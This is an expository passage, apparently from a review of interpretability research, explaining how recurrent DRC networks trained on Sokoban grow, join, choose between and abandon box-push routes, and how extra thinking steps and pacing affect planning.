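This simplified example has a single "right" channel, whose value at each square is 1 or 0. Both extension kernels act in every pass, meaning one run of one layer. A row has squares numbered from 0 to 8, with a box on square 1 and a target on square 7. To get the box to the target, the agent must push it right from each square from 1 to 6. The encoder initially marks only two of these squares: square 1, where the box stands, and square 6, from which the last push puts the box on the target.

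Let $a_t(x)$ be the value at square $x$ after $t$ passes. The update rule is

$$a_{t+1}(x) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ a_t(x-1) + a_t(x) + a_t(x+1) > s(x), \ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The term $a_t(x-1)$ is the forward kernel, $a_t(x+1)$ is the backward kernel, and $a_t(x)$ keeps existing marks. The stopping signal $s(x)$ is 0 everywhere in the version without stopping signals. In the version with them, it is 3 at squares 0 and 7, which keeps those squares blank because the sum on the left can never exceed 3.

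| Square | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the board | | box | | | | | | target | |
| Start | | → | | | | | → | | |
| Pass 1, no stopping signals | → | → | → | | | → | → | → | |
| Pass 2, no stopping signals | → | → | → | → | → | → | → | → | → |
| Pass 1, with stopping signals | | → | → | | | → | → | | |
| Pass 2, with stopping signals | | → | → | → | → | → | → | | |
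| Pass 2, forward kernel only, starting from square 1 | | → | → | → | | | | | |

Growing from both ends completes the six-square route in two passes. Growing only forward from the box's square reaches square 3 in two passes and square 6 in five. In general, a straight route over $L$ squares takes $L-1$ passes from one end and $(L-2)/2$, rounded up, from both ends. Growing from both ends saves half the passes or slightly more.

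Without stopping signals, the same kernels produce two false marks in the first pass. The mark on square 7 means the agent will push the box off its target again, which loses a point. The mark on square 0 means a box will leave that square, but there is no box on it. The agent does need to stand on square 0 for the first push, but the network represents that in its agent-movement channels. By the second pass the marks fill the whole row, so they no longer show where the route begins or ends.

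The real network is less tidy. Its activations vary continuously, the encoder's first marks can cover several squares, and each direction has several channels.

### How growth stops

The spill past the ends also occurs in the real network. Taufeeque and colleagues split the $o$ gate of a "right" channel in the second layer into the contributions from different sources. The extension kernels received a finished rightward route from the first layer, and their output spilled over at the box and at the target. The encoder and the first layer's target channels contributed negative values there, which canceled the spill when all the contributions were summed inside the gate.

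Negative contributions of this kind also stop growth at walls and at squares next to boxes. They come from the encoder or from the entity channels, which mostly mark targets. Since they are terms in a sum, a strong enough positive signal could presumably outweigh them. The game seems to require something like this, because a box may have to cross one target to reach another, and such levels would be unsolvable if every route ended at the first target. A negative value can block the next square, and the extension kernels can also carry it back along a route that has run into an obstacle.

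### Turning corners

Other kernels pass activation from the channel for one direction to the channel for another. The geometry is easiest to write with $\delta_d$ for a move of one square in direction $d$. A push in direction $d$ takes a box from square $x$ to square $x+\delta_d$, and the next push, in direction $d'$, starts there. If the channel for $d$ is active at $x$, there are thus two places where a mark for $d'$ could belong:

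$$x + \delta_d \ \text{ if the push in direction } d' \text{ comes afterwards,} \qquad x - \delta_{d'} \ \text{ if it comes before.}$$

If a box turns down after a push marked "right" on some square, the "down" mark belongs on the next square to the right. If the box was moving down before that push, the "down" mark belongs on the square above. Both are neighbors of the original square, so a single 3x3 filter from "right" to "down" can set both marks. Taufeeque and colleagues found that one turn kernel does handle forward and backward turns together. When $d$ and $d'$ are the same, the formula gives the forward and backward kernels for straight lines.

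The network tries straight routes first because its turn kernels have smaller weights than its straight kernels. Along a rightward route, the straight kernel produces strong "right" marks, while the turn kernels produce weaker "up" and "down" marks on the same squares. Different directions at one square inhibit each other, so the "right" marks suppress the weaker ones. On the last free square before a wall, moving right would push the box into the wall, so the stopping signal cancels the "right" mark. The "up" and "down" marks there are no longer strongly inhibited, and the route can turn. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues describe the same order in their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*: the kernels first extend the plan in a line along each direction, then add turns near walls or near squares that belong to a route in a perpendicular direction.

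Sokoban's rules favor pushing boxes in straight lines. After a push to the right, the agent stands directly behind the box and can push again at once. To push the box down, it first has to walk around to the square above the box, which takes at least two extra moves and needs free squares to walk on. Each extra move lowers the score, so training may have favored weak turn kernels, though nobody has tested this.

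One handmade level shows straight and turning growth together. Two equally good routes connect its box to its target, one going down and then right, the other right and then down. Taufeeque and colleagues added up the activations of a "down" channel and a "right" channel in the second layer. Because of the encoder, both routes were visible by the second tick of the first step. Over the next six ticks, the straight kernels lengthened the pieces, the turn kernels linked "down" pieces to "right" pieces, and growth ended where it met a target or an obstacle. By the fourth of these ticks, one direction had won at the box's square, which settled the choice of route while the pieces were still growing.

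### Part of a model of the game

In planning research, a transition model takes a state and an action and returns the resulting state. The DRC has no built-in transition model, but its extension kernels contain some of the same information. For example, the forward "right" kernel encodes that a box pushed right moves one square to the right.

It is less clear how much of a transition model the kernels represent, and the claim has become more modest. An earlier version of the paper by Taufeeque and colleagues has "finding a transition model" in its title and describes the kernels as one. In the version for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, they make a narrower claim that fits the evidence better, writing that the kernels encode the change in position that results from each action and thus represent "part of a learned transition model".

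The straight and turn kernels encode only where a box goes, while walls and targets enter through separate stopping signals. A full transition model for Sokoban would track the whole board, including the agent's new position after each push, and would rule out any push for which the agent can't reach the square behind the box. The ideal turn kernel doesn't encode whether the agent can get around the box at a corner, so other parts of the network have to catch impossible turns. Taufeeque and colleagues also note that the network has no single representation of a future board and treats each box separately. A search program can compute the position after three pushes and continue from there, but the kernels can't, because they lengthen a box's route without moving the other boxes out of its way.

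Alone, the extension kernels would grow branches in every direction the walls allow. In the real network, growth tends to head toward boxes and targets, as long as the box and the target are no more than about 10 to 15 squares apart. Some channels may guide this growth. In their informal notes on single channels, Taufeeque and colleagues describe one with a "positive field around target" and another that marks all possible paths to targets. But they have not traced how these channels influence the extension kernels, and they list the pull toward boxes and targets among the behaviors they do not yet understand.

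## How segments join and one route is chosen

Segments that grow forward from a box and segments that grow backward from a target are made of marks in the same path channels. When the free ends of two such segments become neighbors, the extension kernels pass activation between them, and the two segments then behave as one route. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a mechanism that chooses between directions at a single square, which affects both how segments join and which of several possible routes survives. They describe no mechanism that acts only at junctions.

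### What happens at a junction

In the earlier single-row example, the two segments meet in the second pass, when square 3 copies its left-hand neighbor's mark and square 4 copies its right-hand neighbor's. Both follow the same rule as every other square, and neither receives information about where its neighbor's mark came from.

Joining increases the support for the marks next to the junction. Before the segments meet, the mark on square 2 has one active neighbor, so the sum $a(x-1)+a(x)+a(x+1)$ in the update rule is 2. Afterwards it has two, and the sum is 3. The same happens on square 5. This makes no difference in the example, because a mark is either 1 or 0, but in the real network the marks next to a junction probably get stronger once it closes.

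The marks need support because they do not last long by themselves. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced $f$, the gate that preserves the old cell state, with its average value at the start of every step, performance dropped by only 2.7%. The same replacement for $i$, $j$ or $o$ left the network unable to solve any level. The layers evidently recompute the route from the previous hidden state at every pass instead of storing it once, and a square keeps its mark as long as the incoming activation supports it. The 2025 paper therefore describes the strength of a route as an equilibrium that the whole path settles into.

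Segments often don't line up, and the turn kernels then have to connect them. Suppose a forward segment runs right along row 3 and has reached column 4, while a backward segment runs along row 4 and starts at column 5. A single "down" push from row 3, column 5 links them. The forward segment supports this push because a "right" push from column 4 puts the box on that square, and the backward segment supports it because the "down" push puts the box where that segment begins.

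Suppose, for illustration, that a straight kernel contributes 1 and a turn kernel 0.6. With only the forward segment present, "right" at row 3, column 5 receives 1 and "down" receives 0.6, so the route continues straight. Once the backward segment is in place, "down" receives 0.6 from each side, or 1.2 in total, and beats "right". If the turn kernels contributed only 0.4, "down" would reach 0.8 and the forward segment would continue past the junction. Whether two misaligned segments join at the first opportunity would therefore depend on the sizes of a few weights and on any nearby stopping signals.

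### No known signal for a match

Nobody has identified a separate signal in a DRC that switches on when a forward and a backward segment meet. The kernels process a junction like any other part of the route.

The informal notes that Taufeeque and colleagues published on individual channels include candidates for a match detector. One long-term channel in the second layer marks rightward box pushes that end on a target, most strongly close to the target. This could mean that a route has reached its goal, but the channel could also be marking a backward segment that has not yet met anything, since that also consists of pushes that end on a target. The label alone therefore doesn't show that the channel is a match detector.

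The network may still have an unidentified signal that a route is complete. Of the 96 channels, 21 have no label, and pool-and-inject could in principle carry such a signal to every square on the board. Pool-and-inject is at least not essential for this, since Guez and colleagues found that a DRC without it ends up playing just as well.

### Two equally good routes

A square can have marks for two directions at once, for instance when a box could leave it along either of two routes. In the handmade level where "down, then right" and "right, then down" are equally good routes, the FAR.AI network chooses the first. At the box's square, "down" and "right" have similar activations on the second tick of the first step. The activations diverge while both routes grow, and "down" wins on the third tick of the second step. The marks for the "right, then down" route fade during the third step.

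Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the outcome to a winner-takes-all mechanism. The weights that connect the short-term path channels for different directions are negative on average, so each direction inhibits the others at the same square. In the gate $j$, for example, a strong "right" mark blocks new support for "down", as it also does when two boxes will cross the same square at different times. The direction with the highest activation therefore weakens the others, which then inhibit it less.

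To test this explanation, the researchers set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero and ran the same level again. Both routes then stayed active, as the explanation predicts. The test covers only one level, built for the purpose, and concerns the average effect of many separate kernels. Still, it tests the mechanism directly, because the researchers removed only the proposed connection.

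The two routes are equally good. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the network chooses "down" over "right" because "down" sustains itself slightly more strongly. This bias is fixed in the weights and is presumably an accident of training.

This experiment revises a conclusion from 2024, when Taufeeque and colleagues saw the decoded plan for a box change partway through a level but found no evidence that the network holds several plans at once or has a way to decide between them. Their probes were poorly suited to finding such plans, because a probe trained on the pushes the agent eventually makes must output "never" along a route the agent rejects, even if some channel marks that route. Both routes appear directly in the channels. Taufeeque and colleagues did observe that an edit can lock the network into one of two equally valued plans, as one would expect if a small addition on one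 side decides the competition.

Long-term channels do not take part in the inhibition, so they can hold a later push at a square that another route occupies. They may also hold some rejected routes. According to the channel notes, one long-term channel seems to hold alternative paths, and disabling it led to slightly longer solutions on some levels. It is unclear how the network distinguishes a rejected alternative from a push that it will need later, because in both cases it stores a second direction at a square where another direction is currently active.

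### How a small lead grows

The following invented example shows how inhibition turns a slight difference into a clear choice. Let $D$ be the activation for "down" at the box's square and $R$ the activation for "right". At each pass, a direction becomes 1.2 times itself minus 0.6 times its rival, with a floor of zero:

$$D' = \max(0,\ 1.2D - 0.6R), \qquad R' = \max(0,\ 1.2R - 0.6D).$$

The second and third columns of the table start from a small lead for "down". The last two start from an exact tie, with the factor for "down" raised from 1.2 to 1.25 to represent the kind of bias found in the FAR.AI network.

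| Pass | Down | Right | Down, from a tie | Right, from a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |

With the small lead, both activations fall at first because each direction inhibits the other. "Right" reaches zero after three passes, and "down" recovers only after that.

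How quickly "down" eliminates "right" depends on the ratio of the difference between their activations to the sum. While both activations are above zero, each pass multiplies the difference $D-R$ by $1.2+0.6=1.8$ and the sum $D+R$ by $1.2-0.6=0.6$. The ratio therefore triples, and "right" is gone once it reaches 1. In the example, the ratio starts at $0.05/1.05$, or 1/21, and goes to 3/21, 9/21 and 27/21, so "right" is gone after three passes. If "down" started at 0.51 instead of 0.55, the ratio would start at 1/101 and the process would take five passes. With an exact tie and equal factors, the ratio would stay at zero and both directions would fade together, so a network benefits from some built-in bias.

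In the real network, activations can't grow without limit, and the neighboring squares keep supplying support. But the example explains a behavior that Taufeeque and colleagues list as unexplained. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes which route the network picks, even though the change gives no reason to prefer the new route. If two routes have nearly equal activations, a small disturbance can decide between them.

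The arithmetic also favors whichever route is established first. A new route at 0.3 drops to zero in a single pass when it meets an established route at 0.9. Bush and colleagues saw something similar in the Cambridge network. After the network had planned a route, they removed a wall to open a shorter one, and in two of their five published examples the decoded plan did not change. They conjectured that the network marks some routes as complete and stops searching. Inhibition would produce the same result without a mark, because the old route suppresses the new one at the square where they diverge. The three examples in which the network did switch are harder to explain with either explanation.

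### Long and short routes

The training reward favors short solutions, so the network might compare the lengths of competing routes. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level where a box can reach its target by a route of 13 squares or one of 7. They wrote all but the last few squares of each route into the network's starting hidden state and let the network finish both routes.

| Squares missing from the 13-square route | Squares missing from the 7-square route | Route the network chose |
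|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 13 squares |
| 3 | 2 | 7 squares |

In the first case, both routes reached the target, and the longer one won. The researchers explain that the straight extension kernels had brought it there with higher activation. In the second case, the longer route needed one more square than before and lost. Each route had the same length in both cases, so length alone cannot have decided the outcome. The agent loses 0.1 points per step, so by choosing the longer route in the first case, the network lost at least 0.6 points on the six extra pushes.

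The 2025 paper concludes that the network picks the route that connects first. The second case fits this well. The first shows that when two routes arrive at about the same time, the stronger one wins, and a longer route can be the stronger one. The straight kernels may have made the difference, as the researchers say, but the longer route also had more squares already marked, and the experiment doesn't separate the two advantages. The first case is also only one level, with a starting memory that would hardly arise in ordinary play, because the network would have completed the 7-square route long before the longer one was nearly finished.

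In ordinary play, the network usually chooses short routes because of that head start. If the toy rule for straight routes also applied here, growth from both ends would complete a route of 7 squares in three passes and one of 13 squares in six. The shorter route would therefore be complete three passes before the longer one, and in the example above three passes were enough to eliminate a rival that started only slightly behind.

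The speed of the kernels thus makes the network favor short routes without measuring their length. Taufeeque and colleagues note that the path channels, which they otherwise compare to a value function, don't capture plan length at all. The preference therefore only roughly matches the reward, which penalizes every step the agent takes, including those needed to walk around a box before a turn. Which route is chosen depends instead on the number of squares and the strength of the kernels. The weaker turn kernels may partly make up for this by slowing down routes with many corners. The network probably also makes mistakes in some levels, for example when the encoder marks most of a long straight route at once while a shorter route with several corners has to grow piece by piece. The researchers don't report how often such mistakes happen on ordinary levels.

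### Two boxes planned to the same target

The choices described so far are between routes for one box. The routes of two boxes can also grow toward the same target, and then at least one route has to change.

Bush and colleagues found that when the Cambridge network plans to push two boxes to the same target, it often changes one of the routes, which they call adaptive planning. In one of their levels, the decoded plan during the first three ticks sends both the upper-left and the lower-left box to the leftmost target. The upper-left box can't reach any other target, so the level would be lost if the lower-left box took this one. Over the fourth and fifth ticks, the lower-left box's route changes to one of the targets at the top. In another level, two routes lead to the lower-right target after the third tick. The lowest box can't reach any other target, and on the next tick the other box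 gets a different one.

A third example shows how both ends of a plan contribute. For the first two steps, the network extends a route from the lower-left box toward one of the lower-right targets, where it conflicts with another box's route. The network then switches the box to a route to the top-left target. It had already built most of this route, so it did not need to plan a new one after the conflict.

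Bush and colleagues take these examples as evidence that the network has learned that a box on a target fills it. The examples are suggestive but, like those of route growth, hand-picked, so they do not show how often the network fails to resolve a conflict or whether it reliably leaves the contested target to the box that has no alternative.

Winner-takes-all inhibition can't resolve this kind of conflict by itself, because it acts between different directions at the same square, and two routes to one target usually enter it from different sides. For example, one box might make its last push to the right from the square on the target's left, while the other makes its last push up from the square below, so neither square has two competing directions. If both routes enter from the same side, their last squares carry the same direction, so the marks merge instead of competing.

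Inhibition could still help at the box's own square. The target without a box keeps growing a backward segment, which may eventually reach one of the two boxes in conflict. The old and new routes then compete at that box's square. A box that can reach only one target never has a second route, which would explain why the box with an alternative is the one that switches. But the new route arrives late and should usually lose to the established one, so something must first weaken the old route or strengthen the new one.

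One channel in the third layer of the FAR.AI network could supply part of what is missing. In the notes by Taufeeque and colleagues, it is positive on targets and negative on squares that boxes will occupy, so it should mark a target at the end of a planned route more weakly than a free target. The third layer feeds the first layer on the next tick, so this difference could affect later growth. This is a guess from a one-line description, and the Cambridge network, where the reassignments were observed, may not have the same channel.

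There is little sign that the network stores the assignment of boxes to targets separately from the routes. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict the next target. Its F1 score was 54.3%, and edits made with it changed the agent's action as intended in only 4.6% of cases on average and 13.2% at best. This is indirect evidence about the full assignment, because the probe covers only the next target, but it fits the idea that a box's target is wherever its chain of arrows ends. Bush and colleagues again decoded routes linking boxes to targets in levels with five or six boxes and as many targets, which also fits this idea, since a fixed list of four pairs could not include a fifth.

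Choosing a route for each box doesn't determine which box the agent should push first. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, turns to a second box, and later comes back to the first, which saves walking. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how or when the network makes these switches.

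## How the network gives up a blocked route

The network often chooses a direction before the rest of the route exists, so some of its choices are wrong. A segment can run into a wall or include a push the agent cannot make. The network then has to erase marks it has made. Taufeeque and colleagues found that in the FAR.AI network the extension kernels, which build the segments, also help remove them.

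### How a segment shrinks

An extension kernel copies a neighbor's activation whether it is positive or negative. At a wall, for example, stopping signals make the path channel negative, and the kernels pass this negative value on to the adjacent square of the route. The mark there gets weaker and gives less support to the square after it. (In channels that mark routes with negative values, all the signs are reversed.)

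When a segment fails, the network shrinks it using the kernel that did not build it. If the segment grew forward from a box, it fails at its end, and the backward kernel carries the negative value back toward the box. If it grew backward from a target, it fails at its beginning, and the forward kernel carries the negative value toward the target.

The following simplified example has a single "right" channel and one row of squares. Square 0 is a wall, and squares 1 to 3 form a dead end that the network has already marked. Square 4 belongs to a segment that continues to a target further right, and this segment keeps its value at 1. At each pass, squares 1 to 3 take the average of their two neighbors:

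$$a_{t+1}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,a_t(x-1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a_t(x+1).$$

The first term is the forward kernel and the second is the backward kernel.

| | Square 0 (wall) | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pass 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pass 2 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Pass 4 | −1 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Final values, wall at −1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
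| Final values, wall at 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Final values, square 0 at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The effect of the wall moves one square per pass. If the wall is blank, the marks in the dead end weaken but all survive. They start to disappear only if the wall is negative. In the last row, square 0 belongs to a segment from a box instead of being a wall. The route then has support at both ends and keeps its full strength, so the same averaging rule favors a completed route over a dead end.

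The effect also fades with distance from the wall, and no signal in the example identifies the square where the wrong choice was made, which is where a backtracking search program would return. The marks near the wall disappear first, and how far the loss spreads depends on the strength of the support from the other end.

### A dead end on a 20x20 board

Taufeeque and colleagues followed this process on a 20x20 level. The network trained only on 10x10 boards, but its convolutional layers can run on a board of any size.

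1. One segment grows forward from the box and another grows backward from the target.
2. The backward segment reaches D1, the first of three decision squares, and goes straight on, as the stronger straight kernels favor.
3. At the later decision squares, D2 and D3, the segment turns and then hits a wall.
4. The wall's negative activation spreads back along the segment and cancels it. The segment grew backward from the target, so the forward kernels do this.
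5. The other branch keeps growing until it reaches the segment from the box, which completes the route.

To check that the wall's negative activation stopped the route, the researchers forced it to be positive. The plan then ran through the wall. The extension kernels therefore have no separate check for walls, and a wall stops a route only by making the activation at its own square negative. The intervention is stronger evidence about how routes stop than about how they shrink, because no failure propagates back along a route that can pass through the wall.

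The researchers also ran a broader test on 512 levels. They looked for negative activations next to squares on a planned route and replaced each with its absolute value. They counted the change as a success if the activation at the neighboring route square no longer fell.

| Channels | Success rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Long-term | 85.1% ± 5.0 |
| Short-term | 48.9% ± 3.3 |

Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the gap to the different roles of the two kinds of channel. Negative activations in long-term channels mostly cancel failed routes. In short-term channels, they also come from the winner-takes-all competition and from rules of thumb that keep boxes out of traps, so a route square can lose activation for reasons unrelated to its neighbor. Changing the neighbor won't prevent those losses. The researchers expect that excluding such cases would raise the short-term figure.

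The explanation is reasonable, but the test has two limits. It covers only one step, from a negative square to its neighbor, so the evidence for a retreat over many squares still comes from the 20x20 level and the shape of the kernels. Also, replacing a negative value with its absolute value both removes an inhibiting signal and adds a supporting one, so some of the neighbors may have kept their activation only because of the added support. Setting the value to zero would have removed the inhibition without adding support.

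The balance between support and inhibition also matters. On a 40x40 version of the level, the researchers multiplied the filters that update the hidden state by 1.4 to help routes grow further. The plan got stuck in a loop, while activations elsewhere changed rapidly and at random. Presumably the marks in the loop supported each other so strongly that negative signals could no longer erase them.

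### Routes the agent cannot push

A box route can avoid every wall and still be impossible, because the agent has to stand behind the box for each push. Bush and colleagues published five examples in which the Cambridge network first plans such a route and then drops it. They call this evaluative planning. They built the levels by hand, as they did for their other examples.

- In three of the levels, the first plan sends a box through a corridor, but the agent can't get to the square from which it would have to push. In one of these it cannot get below the box to push it up, and in another it cannot get above the box to push it down. In the third, it cannot push the box up onto the target at the end. The network changes each plan to a longer route.
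- In another level, the first tick produces the shortest route to a target, which needs a push to the left that the agent can't make. The decoded plan changes to a longer route on the very next tick.
- In the remaining level, the plan after one tick sends the upper-left box down into a corridor and then right to a target. Once inside, the box would block the corridor. The agent could not get to its left side to push it right, and it could never reach another box and target at the lower left. Over the next few ticks, the network switches to a longer route that avoids the corridor.

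The change within a single tick probably involves more than a shrinking segment, because a signal that passes between neighboring squares can move at most three squares per tick. The encoder or another channel may weaken the route directly at the square with the impossible push, which would be faster. A small filter could detect a wall in the square behind the box.

No small filter could detect the problem with the blocked corridor, because the problem depends on where the agent must walk later. Another experiment by Bush and colleagues suggests how the network might handle such cases. They built 200 levels in which one box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and a second box and target lie at the far end. The obvious first push puts the box on the near target and closes the corridor, making the level unsolvable. The Cambridge network fails all 200 levels unless it gets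 extra time to compute.

The researchers tried two kinds of edit with the probe vectors. One marked the corridor entrance as a square the agent will step onto, as if the network had already planned the agent's walk to the second box. The other marked the first box to be pushed out of the way. In the second layer, the agent edit was highly successful, while the box edit did no better than random vectors. In the third layer, the box edit did much better than the agent edit.

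Bush and colleagues infer that the network detects conflicts between plans in the second layer or between the second and third, and that the third layer then updates the box routes. Where this detection happens is uncertain, because the third layer's output returns to the first layer on the next tick and an edit in any layer soon affects the others. But the result shows that a mark on the agent's route can make the network drop a box route that no wall obstructs. This fits the blocked-corridor example, where the box would block a corridor the agent needs to walk through.

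Nobody has traced this effect through the weights of either network, so it is unclear whether the agent's route produces a negative activation that then spreads along the box route, as happens at a wall, or acts in some other way.

### When a wall appears

Walls never move in a normal level. To see whether the network would revise its plan, Bush and colleagues added a wall after the first step of five levels, on a square that the planned route had to cross. In all five, the decoded plan changed to a working route within the six steps they published. In one level, the plan was to push the central box straight down to its target, and the new route went left, down and then right. In another, the new route went right, down, left and then up.

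No new walls appeared during training, but the mechanism found in the FAR.AI network would handle one without any special provision. The new wall shows up in the next image of the board, and the encoder makes the path channels negative at that square. The marks on both sides of the wall lose support, the mark at the box's square weakens, and other directions can take over there.

A wall keeps its effect for as long as it is on the board, because the encoder renews the negative signal at every tick. A temporary edit to the memory does not last in the same way. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that their 2024 edits wore off because they had changed only one square and the activations at other squares were still inconsistent with the edit. Similarly, in the averaging example, if a single square in the middle of a fully supported route is set to −1 once, it recovers over the following passes.

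### When a wall disappears

The table describes the reverse experiment, in which Bush and colleagues removed a wall to open a shorter route to the same target.

| Planned route | Shorter route after the removal | Wall removed after | Plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, right, down | Straight right | Step 1 | Yes |
| Around a wall | Straight down | Step 1 | Yes |
| Left, up, right | Right, up | Step 2 | Yes |
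| Up and around a wall | Shorter, directions not given | Step 2 | No |
| Right, up, left, down | Left, up | Step 3 | No |

The difference between adding and removing walls makes sense if negative activation clears old routes. A new wall creates a negative signal on the planned route. Removing a wall creates none, since the planned route still works and every square on it keeps its support. The shorter route this opens can replace the old one only by winning the competition at the box's square, where the old route already has an advantage.

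Bush and colleagues conjecture that the network marks some routes as complete. The two failures fit this conjecture, but they also fit the alternative explanation, inhibition. If inhibition is responsible, a route is "finished" only in the sense that it is strong enough to suppress new ones.

The timing in the table fits inhibition, since a route that has had more time to settle should be harder to replace. The network changed its plan in both levels where the wall disappeared after the first step, in one of the two where it disappeared after the second, and not in the one where it disappeared after the third. However, there are only five levels, and the two earliest removals also opened completely straight routes. The encoder and the straight kernels favor such routes, so the network may have switched to them because of their shape and not because the old routes were still weak. Removing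 the same wall from the same level after one, two, three and more steps could separate the two explanations.

The two accounts also differ on what should happen along the new route. If the network stops searching once a route is complete, hardly any marks should appear there. If inhibition is responsible, marks should grow through the gap from the target's side and stop only near the box, where they meet the old route. The published pictures do not show which account is right, because the probes may miss a route that the network marks but rejects. The path channels of the FAR.AI network would show such marks directly, but Taufeeque and colleagues have not reported an experiment with disappearing walls.

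## Thinking time and the distance a plan can span

A DRC builds its routes square by square, but it normally has to move at every step, even while the routes are incomplete. On the 20x20 board described earlier, the marks had spread only 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target after four steps, and the agent had already made four moves by then. One bad push can make a level unsolvable. Extra time before the first move should therefore help, and in experiments on both networks it does, within limits.

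### Extra steps before the first move

Guez and colleagues gave their DRC extra thinking steps at the start of each level. In each one, the network receives the same board again and runs all its ticks, but the agent doesn't move. The DRC solved considerably more levels with these steps, and Guez and colleagues counted this as one of three signs of planning.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found that six thinking steps raised the FAR.AI network's success rate on medium levels by 4.7%. The rate fell slightly beyond 16 steps. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues linked the same 4.7% to showing the network the first board ten times, so it is uncertain how many steps produced the gain. The Cambridge network also solved more medium and hard levels when Bush and colleagues gave it up to five thinking steps.

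Much of the gain comes from avoiding hasty pushes. In levels that the FAR.AI network solved with six thinking steps but not without them, the agent without extra time put its first box on a target about four steps too early. In one such level, it moved a box out of the way, then pushed a second box toward its target and cut a third box off from its target. After six thinking steps, it pushed the second box onto its target first, which left room for the others. Extra time can also make play worse. In another level, the agent solved the puzzle either way, but after thinking it started with a different box and had to walk back for the rest.

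Levels that needed more thinking steps tended to have longer optimal solutions, but the number of thinking steps was only weakly related to how many positions the search program A* had to examine. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that the DRC works differently from A*. Route growth would explain both results. A long route takes more passes to complete, but alternative branches take no extra time because, unlike in A*, they grow in parallel.

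The decoded plans improve during thinking steps too. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps in each of 1,000 levels, which gave the Cambridge network 15 extra ticks. After each tick, they decoded the box and agent labels and compared them with what the agent later did. The macro F1 score, the average of the F1 scores for the five labels, rose over the 15 ticks in all three layers. Taufeeque and colleagues saw the same improvement in the FAR.AI network, where the decoded chains of pushes starting at the boxes also got longer.

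A higher score here only means that the decoded plan agrees better with the agent's later moves. That would happen even if the network settled on a bad plan. The agent also solves more levels, which is the evidence that the later plans are better.

The benefit of thinking steps appears early in training. Bush and colleagues tested the Cambridge network after every million of its first 50 million training steps. The versions whose plans improved most during five thinking steps also gained the most in levels solved. This is only a correlation, and many abilities improve together early in training. In the FAR.AI network, most of the benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps. After about 200 million, it held steady on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the network had by then become better at taking extra time when a medium level needed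 it.

### Walking in circles

The FAR.AI network can take extra time without help from a researcher. Its agent sometimes walks away from a square and returns to it without touching a box, which Taufeeque and colleagues call pacing. Each step loses 0.1 points and the full cycle leaves the board unchanged, so pacing looks like a flaw that training should have removed. After merging overlapping cycles, Taufeeque and colleagues counted 13,702 on medium levels, most of which began within the first five steps.

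To test whether the cycles give the network more time to compute, the researchers compared steps inside cycles with other steps on hard levels. They paired each cycle step with a step from another level at the same time step, because plans look very different early and late in a level.

| | Steps in cycles | Other steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plan's F1 score (for cycles, at their first step) | 51.13% ± 1.52 | 68.13% ± 1.45 |
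| Average change in F1 score per step | 0.96% ± 0.15 | 0.60% ± 0.15 |
| Squares added to the plan per step | 2.03 | 1.37 |

The first row shows that the agent tends to walk in circles when its plan is still poor. The second row is weaker evidence that circling helps, because a poor plan has more room to improve and the researchers matched steps by time, not by plan quality.

When Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network six thinking steps at the start, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. They also replaced cycles with the same number of thinking steps, during which the agent stood still. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then made the same moves it had made after walking the cycle, for 30 steps or more. The median solution on the easiest training levels takes 30 steps, so for many levels this is the whole solution. The walking itself evidently made little difference.

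The evidence that training rewards the delay comes from further DRC(3,3) networks, which Taufeeque and colleagues trained for 800 million steps with an action for standing still that the original network lacked. The penalty for a move was still 0.1 points, while the penalty for standing still was 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1. The lower the penalty for standing still, the more often the agents did it, but the total number of steps they spent on cycles and standing still remained roughly constant. Standing still therefore mostly replaced circling, as one would expect if the purpose of circling is to pass time.

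A rough calculation shows why a delay can increase the agent's expected reward. Suppose the agent is 30 moves from finishing a level and would succeed half the time if it set off at once. After discounting, the finishing bonus is about 4.0 points at the start, or 2.0 on average. A two-step circle loses 0.2 points in step penalties and reduces the bonus to about 3.8. Circling therefore earns more on average if it raises the chance of success above $(2.0+0.2)/3.8$, or about 58%. With the Cambridge team's smaller step penalty, the threshold is about 54%. The calculation leaves out the rewards for single boxes and the penalties for wandering around in a lost level. The same trade-off may explain why the FAR.AI network still starts too early in some levels, since setting off at once earns more points on average if extra time rarely changes the outcome.

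Some of the cycles are probably accidents. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which the agent could reach a box by two equally good paths. It took three steps to the right, came back and went left. The agent may have followed one plan until another replaced it, which would look like pacing. They also trained a probe to detect whether the agent was in a cycle, but its F1 score was only 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes, so the network seems to have no clear internal signal for pacing. The agent may simply pace while no route is strong enough to determine its next move, though nobody has tested this.

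### Corridors of different lengths

If thinking steps help by giving routes time to grow, longer routes should need more thinking steps. Bush and colleagues tested this with corridor levels like those in the previous section, where pushing the nearer box onto the entrance target cuts the agent off from the box at the far end. The agent starts beside the nearer box, so it can make this mistake in a single move. To solve the level, it has to push that box out of the way and enter the corridor.

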